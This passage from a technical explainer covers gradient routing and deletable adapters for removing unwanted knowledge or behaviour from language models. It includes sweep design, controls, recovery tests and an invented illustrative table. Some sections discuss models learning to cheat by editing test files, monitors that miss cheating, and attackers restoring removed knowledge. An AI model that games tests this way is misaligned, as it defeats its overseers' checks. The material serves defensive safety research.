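A related method teaches the deletable adapter the unwanted trait before the main training. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it. They keep it switched on while they train a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits, then discard the first. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second one less towards learning it. This is the second step of absorption on its own, without gradient masks.

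One of the researchers' nine experiments involved a new capability rather than a behaviour. The training data taught a model to answer in French written in a cipher, and the researchers wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. With ordinary fine-tuning, the quality of the enciphered French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher. So an added adapter can keep a newly taught skill out of the retained parameters, at least when the adapter has learned that skill first.

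Over-absorption can occur here too. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so they first gave it a temporary adapter for following them. Without this adapter, the inoculation adapter would have learned to follow instructions along with the unwanted trait, and discarding the inoculation adapter would have removed both.

Ward and colleagues tried an inoculation adapter in their coding experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model, and GRAFT did better. They take this as a sign that a fixed adapter's good predictions don't fully explain GRAFT's success, though they ran each method only once.

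### How much capacity does a behaviour need?

REX removes a model's knowledge of virology, which consists of many separate facts, and most of them take up some space in its parameters. GRAFT removes a tendency to cheat, which may be little more than a habit of choosing one familiar action over another. Qwen3-8B could already edit a test file before GRAFT began, so the deletable adapter only had to learn when to do it.

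*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a numerical argument that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. An attempt may be thousands of tokens long, but the model learns from it mainly through a single reward, which carries about one bit of information. In one experiment, training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided roughly 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for the model used had 3 million parameters, and adapters of that size learned as well as the full network did.

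For GRAFT, the same estimate gives at most about 205,000 bits, because training on Qwen3-8B lasted 200 steps with up to 1,024 attempts per step on the main task. The deletable adapter had well over 100 parameters per bit, so by this standard it was far larger than it needed to be.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning on just 13 parameters to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution must also learn its irrelevant details, whereas rewards indicate which details matter.

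Learning knowledge is closer to the supervised case. Thinking Machines found that small adapters keep up with full training on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but fall behind on large ones. The adapters kept learning, but more slowly past a point that depended on their size. A deletable part that is too small for its subject might therefore still improve with more training, but inefficiently.

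How much capacity a developer should provide depends on the training method as well as on whether the aim is to confine knowledge or behaviour. In the 32-billion-parameter coding experiment, the aim was to confine a behaviour, but the model learned to cheat by imitating recorded examples of up to 16,384 tokens. The estimate of one bit per attempt does not apply there, because supervised training gave the deletable adapter a much richer signal.

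That experiment also shows that removing a behaviour can involve more than deleting the parameters that learned it. When a prompt told the models to look for ways to cheat, the untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on honest solutions. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while a version without routing cheated on about 80% of tasks. The GRAFT model's original parameters were frozen, so they kept the untrained model's tendency to follow such a prompt, and the retained adapter must have been suppressing it. The retained adapter may have learned to counteract the deletable one during training and continued to do so after deletion.

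Finally, keeping a behaviour out of the rest of the model can take more parameters than learning it. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters and froze everything else, so no other parameters could learn the behaviour. A deletable adapter has to learn undetected cheating faster than the retained adapter does. In the toy model, if the monitor misses 90% of the cheating, the retained adapter learns 47% of the behaviour when the adapters are equal in size and 90% when the deletable adapter is a tenth as large. These figures leave out GRAFT's doubled gradients and any specialisation. In Ward and colleagues' small environments, GRAFT often still produced much less cheating than ordinary training when the monitor's detection rate was lowered to 10%. Those results can't test the toy model's figures, because the adapters were always equal in size and the anchor updates in those runs also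 penalised flagged attempts.

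## Testing whether a chosen size works

The most informative way to find a good size for a deletable part is to run a sweep, training the same model several times, changing only the capacity share, and comparing the results. Anyone judging another team's choice can ask whether the team ran a sweep and which of the steps below they skipped.

Sweeps take little compute on small models, such as SGTM's bilingual model with 64 million parameters. They will reveal large mistakes, though the best number of deletable parameters for a small model may not be the best for a much larger one.

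### Designing the sweep

A useful test compares at least four widely spaced sizes and keeps the model's total size, training text, number of steps and masking rule the same. If each MLP has 2,048 hidden units, the sizes could be 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 deletable units, or 0.8%, 3.1%, 12.5% and 50% of the MLP.

Testing only two sizes isn't enough, because a smaller intervention isn't always gentler. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that partly shuts off selected neurons in an already trained model. On one benchmark, acting on a fifth as many neurons made forgetting worse (0.101 instead of 0.055, where lower is better) and reduced general performance from 0.418 to 0.354. With fewer neurons to act on, the method shut each one off more strongly. Gradient routing works differently, but its results could also get better and then worse as the size changes.

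The deletable part should contain only one kind of parameter, so that the sweep changes its size but not its composition. SGTM's bilingual design has one deletable attention head per layer. If a developer copied it and varied only the number of hidden units, the head would make up two thirds of the deletable parameters at 16 units and 3% at 1,024. Putting all the heads in the retained part and varying only the hidden units is simpler.

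Each size needs several seeds. A 90% confidence interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three seeds, and slightly less than one with five. Cloud and colleagues trained at least five models per setting in their story experiments, while Roland and colleagues trained three in most of theirs and only one at 2 billion parameters and above.

The next sweep uses a different data share, such as 16% instead of 4%, with the amount of retain text adjusted to keep the total constant. If the best size changes, it depends on how much the deletable part has to learn. Another sweep returns to the original data share and changes the undiscovered rate, perhaps from 20% to 5%. This rate must be above zero to measure leakage, because the formula divides by the number of undiscovered tokens.

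The hidden labels should resemble the labeller's real mistakes. Shilov and colleagues hid the labels of random Spanish stories, so the unlabelled stories were much like the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and the deletable parameters may also be worse at absorbing what the network learns from them.

Four sizes, three seeds and three combinations of data share and undiscovered rate add up to 36 training runs, before any controls.

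### Three controls

**The same parameters without routing.** Deleting half of any network will damage it. To measure the damage from deletion itself, researchers can train a control model at each size with the same deletable units but no gradient masks, then delete those units. Everything else should match the routed model, including any repair training. Cloud and colleagues did this at one size and found that deletion had almost no effect. Their control included the same small penalty on activations as the routed model.

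A model trained with perfect filtering shows how high the forget loss would be if the network had never seen the forget data. A second filtered model, with the same labels missing as the routed model, shows what the developer could have achieved without routing. Neither filtered model has a deletable part, so the developer can use the same two for every size.

A filtered model's retain loss depends on how long it is trained. Shilov and colleagues trained the filtered Wikipedia models for as many steps as the others, but gave the filtered bilingual models only one pass through the remaining text. Either choice is reasonable.

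**Constant total parameters.** If a developer adds deletable units to a full-sized network, the whole model gets larger and may predict better for that reason alone. Reserving the deletable units within a fixed width keeps the total constant but shrinks the retained part. If 1,024 of 2,048 MLP units are deletable, ablation leaves half the MLP width. Comparing the ablated model with an ordinary model of that smaller width shows how much of its higher loss comes from having fewer units. As a further check, a developer can train the largest deletable size both ways, with added units and with reserved ones.

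### Loss, calibration and leakage

The first step is to measure forget and retain loss with the deletable part in place and compare both with an ordinary model's. If the forget loss is already high, the full model never learned the subject well, so a high loss after ablation is weak evidence of removal.

The next step is to delete the deletable part and measure both losses again before any repair training. If the retain loss jumps, training briefly on retain data and measuring a third time can show whether the network lost the ability or only depended on the deleted units.

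Ablating a module gradually can also reveal whether the core depends on it. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of one GRAM module by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, the model steadily improved at the module's subject, while its performance on general text stayed flat. A change in general performance would have shown that the core relied on the module.

The next step is calibration. Ablation can leave a model giving some words absurdly low probabilities, which inflates the loss without showing that the model lost any knowledge. A word with a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7, whereas guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Shilov and colleagues correct this by adding a learned bias $b_i$ to the score $s_i$ of each token in the vocabulary:

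$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + b_j}}$$

Calibration sets the biases to minimise $L_{\text{forget}} + 100\,L_{\text{retain}}$. The factor of 100 keeps the correction from improving forget loss by worsening loss on ordinary text. Each bias is the same in every context, so it can make a Spanish word more likely overall but cannot help the model predict where the word belongs. If a word makes up 1% of the forget text and calibration raises its probability to 1% everywhere, its loss falls from 20.7 to 4.6. Any loss that calibration removes came from suppressed words rather than missing knowledge.

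The filtered models need the same calibration, or the comparison will favour one method. Shilov and colleagues calibrated even the models that had never trained on forget data. They did not calibrate when measuring leakage, to simplify comparisons between model sizes, so their leakage figures and their other losses are on different scales.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues estimate the equivalent number of forget tokens by interpolating linearly between the two nearest ordinary models on their baseline curve. In a size sweep, a single curve can understate leakage, because a model that has lost half its MLP units predicts everything less well, which raises its forget loss. The largest sizes therefore need their own curve, made from ordinary models as narrow as the retained part.

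### Recovery by fine-tuning

A model can have a high forget loss and still hold most of the knowledge in a form that brief training would restore. Shilov and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning all the parameters of their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text, then counting the steps each model took to match the biology loss of a model trained on all the data.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
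|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, the unlearning method that REX uses for its cleanup, had mostly hidden the knowledge. SGTM's model needed about two thirds as much biology text as the whole Wikipedia dataset contained, so it had to relearn the subject almost as thoroughly as the filtered models did. The 25-step difference between SGTM and the weak filter is too small to mean much.

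SGTM's model was also slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered ones, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as good at general knowledge, taken at 8,500 of 9,689 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weak-filter checkpoint, so general weakness does not explain its resistance to relearning. However, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

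To imitate an attacker with little data, Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of data instead of counting steps. They fine-tuned their 800-million-parameter model on 512 sequences from each removed domain, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of the domain's training text. They allowed up to 200 passes through this sample and recorded the lowest loss on separate test text. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did.

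On children's stories, they used 128 sequences and 75 steps. The table gives compute ratios, including those for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it should forget.

| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
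| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DEMix has by far the best scores in the two columns on removed topics, but its score on general stories shows that the model was bad at everything. Cloud and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. After retraining on 64 forget stories, their routed model had a higher forget loss than one treated with RMU, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for the routed model's worse general performance.

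In a size sweep, a model with more deleted units may recover more slowly during fine-tuning simply because it has fewer units left to train. SGTM's ablation sets a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to zero. With the usual activation functions, the gradients on those weights are then also zero, so fine-tuning cannot restore the unit. A model that has lost 1,024 units must therefore relearn the subject with half of each MLP. Giving the deleted units small random weights before fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer, and a determined attacker might do the same.

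### Planting knowledge in known parameters

These tests all infer where a model stores knowledge from how it performs. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They further trained two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 invented people, and used gradient masks to control which weights could learn each person's email address, phone number and other details.

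They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a different random 5% of the weights eligible for masking. All weights were eligible except those in the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. Three groups served as forget data and three as retain data, so the details to be forgotten occupied 15% of the eligible weights.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied existing unlearning methods and measured how well the changes to each weight distinguished the forget regions from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO, one of these methods, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a reference method that knew the correct weights. But it scored only 0.515 for separation, while the reference method scored 0.915. A model can therefore stop giving the unwanted answers even when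 the unlearning method barely targeted the weights that learned them.

The location affected how well the researchers could recover the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on other people's details, then prompted each model up to 200 times per person. The reference method resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses, but SimNPO protected numerical details such as phone numbers equally well, so precise targeting did not always help.

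*LACUNA* gives no direct evidence about the best size, because all its regions were the same size. These regions would also work poorly as deletable parameters. They consist of scattered weights from models that had already been trained, so setting them to zero would erase general knowledge too.

Planted facts would work well for comparing models with different amounts of deletable parameters. A developer could add invented people and their phone numbers to the forget data, label only some of them as data to forget, and ask each model for the unlabeled people's numbers after deleting those parameters. The numbers appear in no other text and would be very hard to guess, so nearly every correct answer would be evidence that the model had stored a number outside the deleted parameters.

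### An invented sweep

The numbers below are made up to show how to interpret a sweep. Forget data is 4% of the training tokens, the labeller misses 20% of it, and each layer has 2,048 hidden units. The losses are calibrated averages over three seeds. For the filtered models, "after" means at the end of training.

| Model | Forget loss before | Forget loss after | Retain loss before | Retain loss after | Leakage | Steps to recover |
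|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.60 | – | 2.80 | – | – | – |
| Filtered, perfect labels | – | 3.50 | – | 2.80 | – | 300 |
| Filtered, 20% missed | – | 2.95 | – | 2.80 | 1 | 190 |
| 16 deletable units | 2.85 | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 0.80 | 195 |
| 64 deletable units | 2.67 | 3.36 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 0.10 | 270 |
| 256 deletable units | 2.63 | 3.40 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 0.08 | 275 |
| 1,024 deletable units | 2.62 | 3.80 | 2.82 | 3.30 | 0 | 290 |

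Sixteen units are too few. The full model performs poorly on the subject, and the ablated model forgets it hardly better than a filtered model with the same missing labels.

At 1,024 units, the forget loss and leakage look excellent, but the retain loss has risen by 0.48 to 3.30. Another warning sign is that the forget loss is even higher than that of the model that never saw the forget data. Suppose an ordinary model with 1,024 units per layer has a retain loss of 2.90. Lost width then explains only 0.10 of the 0.50 gap between 3.30 and the wider ordinary model's 2.80. If brief repair training lowers the retain loss only to 3.21, most of the remaining damage is probably the loss of general ability that the deletable part had absorbed.

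Between 64 and 256 units, 64 looks slightly better, because going from 64 to 256 raises the forget loss after ablation by 0.04 but the retain loss by 0.06. If deletion in the unrouted control with 64 units raises both losses by only 0.02, then routing accounts for nearly all of the 0.69 rise in forget loss.

If the developer raises the data share to 16%, the gap between the full model's forget loss and the ordinary model's grows from 0.07 to 0.24 with 64 units, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 with 256. A developer who also wants to offer the full model should then choose 256 units. Better labels help the smallest deletable part most, because it was absorbing the least. Lowering the undiscovered rate to 5% raises the forget loss after ablation from 3.00 to 3.28 with 16 units, but only from 3.36 to 3.45 with 64.

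### Telling the problems apart

A single trained model is rarely enough to tell which problem it has, so comparing results across the sweep is more informative. For example, a low forget loss after ablation could come from too few deletable units or too many missing labels.

| Problem | Pattern across the sweep | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Leakage, or forget loss before ablation, is high at small sizes and falls as the deletable part grows | Make the deletable part larger |
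| Too large | Ablation raises retain loss, the rise grows with size, and brief repair does not reverse it | Train more often on retain data with the deletable part off, then make it smaller |
| Unstable training | The loss diverges, or seeds disagree before ablation | Lower the learning rate, then check the masks and optimizer |
| Missing labels | Forget loss after ablation is low at every size and rises when the undiscovered rate falls | Improve the labeller |
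| Masks too strict | Forget loss before ablation is high at every size | Let some forget batches update shared parameters |

The first test should be whether results are stable across random seeds, because the other measurements mean little if repeating a run would change them. This test should include the losses before ablation, when the deletable parameters are still in place. If three runs have nearly the same losses before ablation but very different losses after it, training was stable, but the runs came to depend on the deletable parameters to different degrees.

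The next step is to check the labels, since bad labels affect every size. Enlarging the deletable part may compensate for some missing labels, but Roland and colleagues had to shrink their modules when half the labels were missing. Labellers can also flag harmless text by mistake. The full model then does well on the wrongly flagged subjects, but the ablated model does badly on them at every size, which could look like over-absorption. Testing those subjects separately helps to distinguish mislabelling from over-absorption.

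Adjusting the masks and the size is worthwhile only after that. The developer should change them one at a time to see which one matters, whereas SGTM's later Wikipedia runs changed both at once.

### How well does loss measure danger?

Even a careful sweep measures how well a model predicts text, but the developer wants to know whether someone could use the model to cause harm. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may be an incomplete measure. Shilov and colleagues could not test for dangerous capabilities directly because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP.

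An average loss can hide how a rise is spread across tokens. It rises by 0.5 if every token's loss rises by 0.5, but also if one token in 20 gets worse by 10 and the rest don't change. Shilov and colleagues therefore examined the losses of individual tokens, and found moderate rises across much of the biology text rather than a few extreme ones. Roland and colleagues looked at selected sentences. In one about a herpes virus, removing the virology module mainly affected predictions of specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", and the model still predicted ordinary grammar well.

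Testing individual facts shows more clearly what a model has learned. For some Wikipedia articles, Ghosal and colleagues compared their model with one retrained without the article. They separated facts that the retrained model could not predict from those it could still predict using other text. Ablation should remove only the facts that the retrained model could not predict. A method that also removed the others would remove too much, so it is not a sign of leakage if the ablated model can still predict them.

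Reading the model's output can help too. Given the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about an alien when its module for alien stories was on. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The second story was still coherent, which the average loss would not have shown.

A high loss also does not protect against someone who puts the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. They also warn that a large model may learn a dangerous skill from very few examples, so a 95% compute penalty on biology could be less reassuring than it sounds.

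Most of these measurements come from models trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules, so a developer should repeat the main tests on the finished model.
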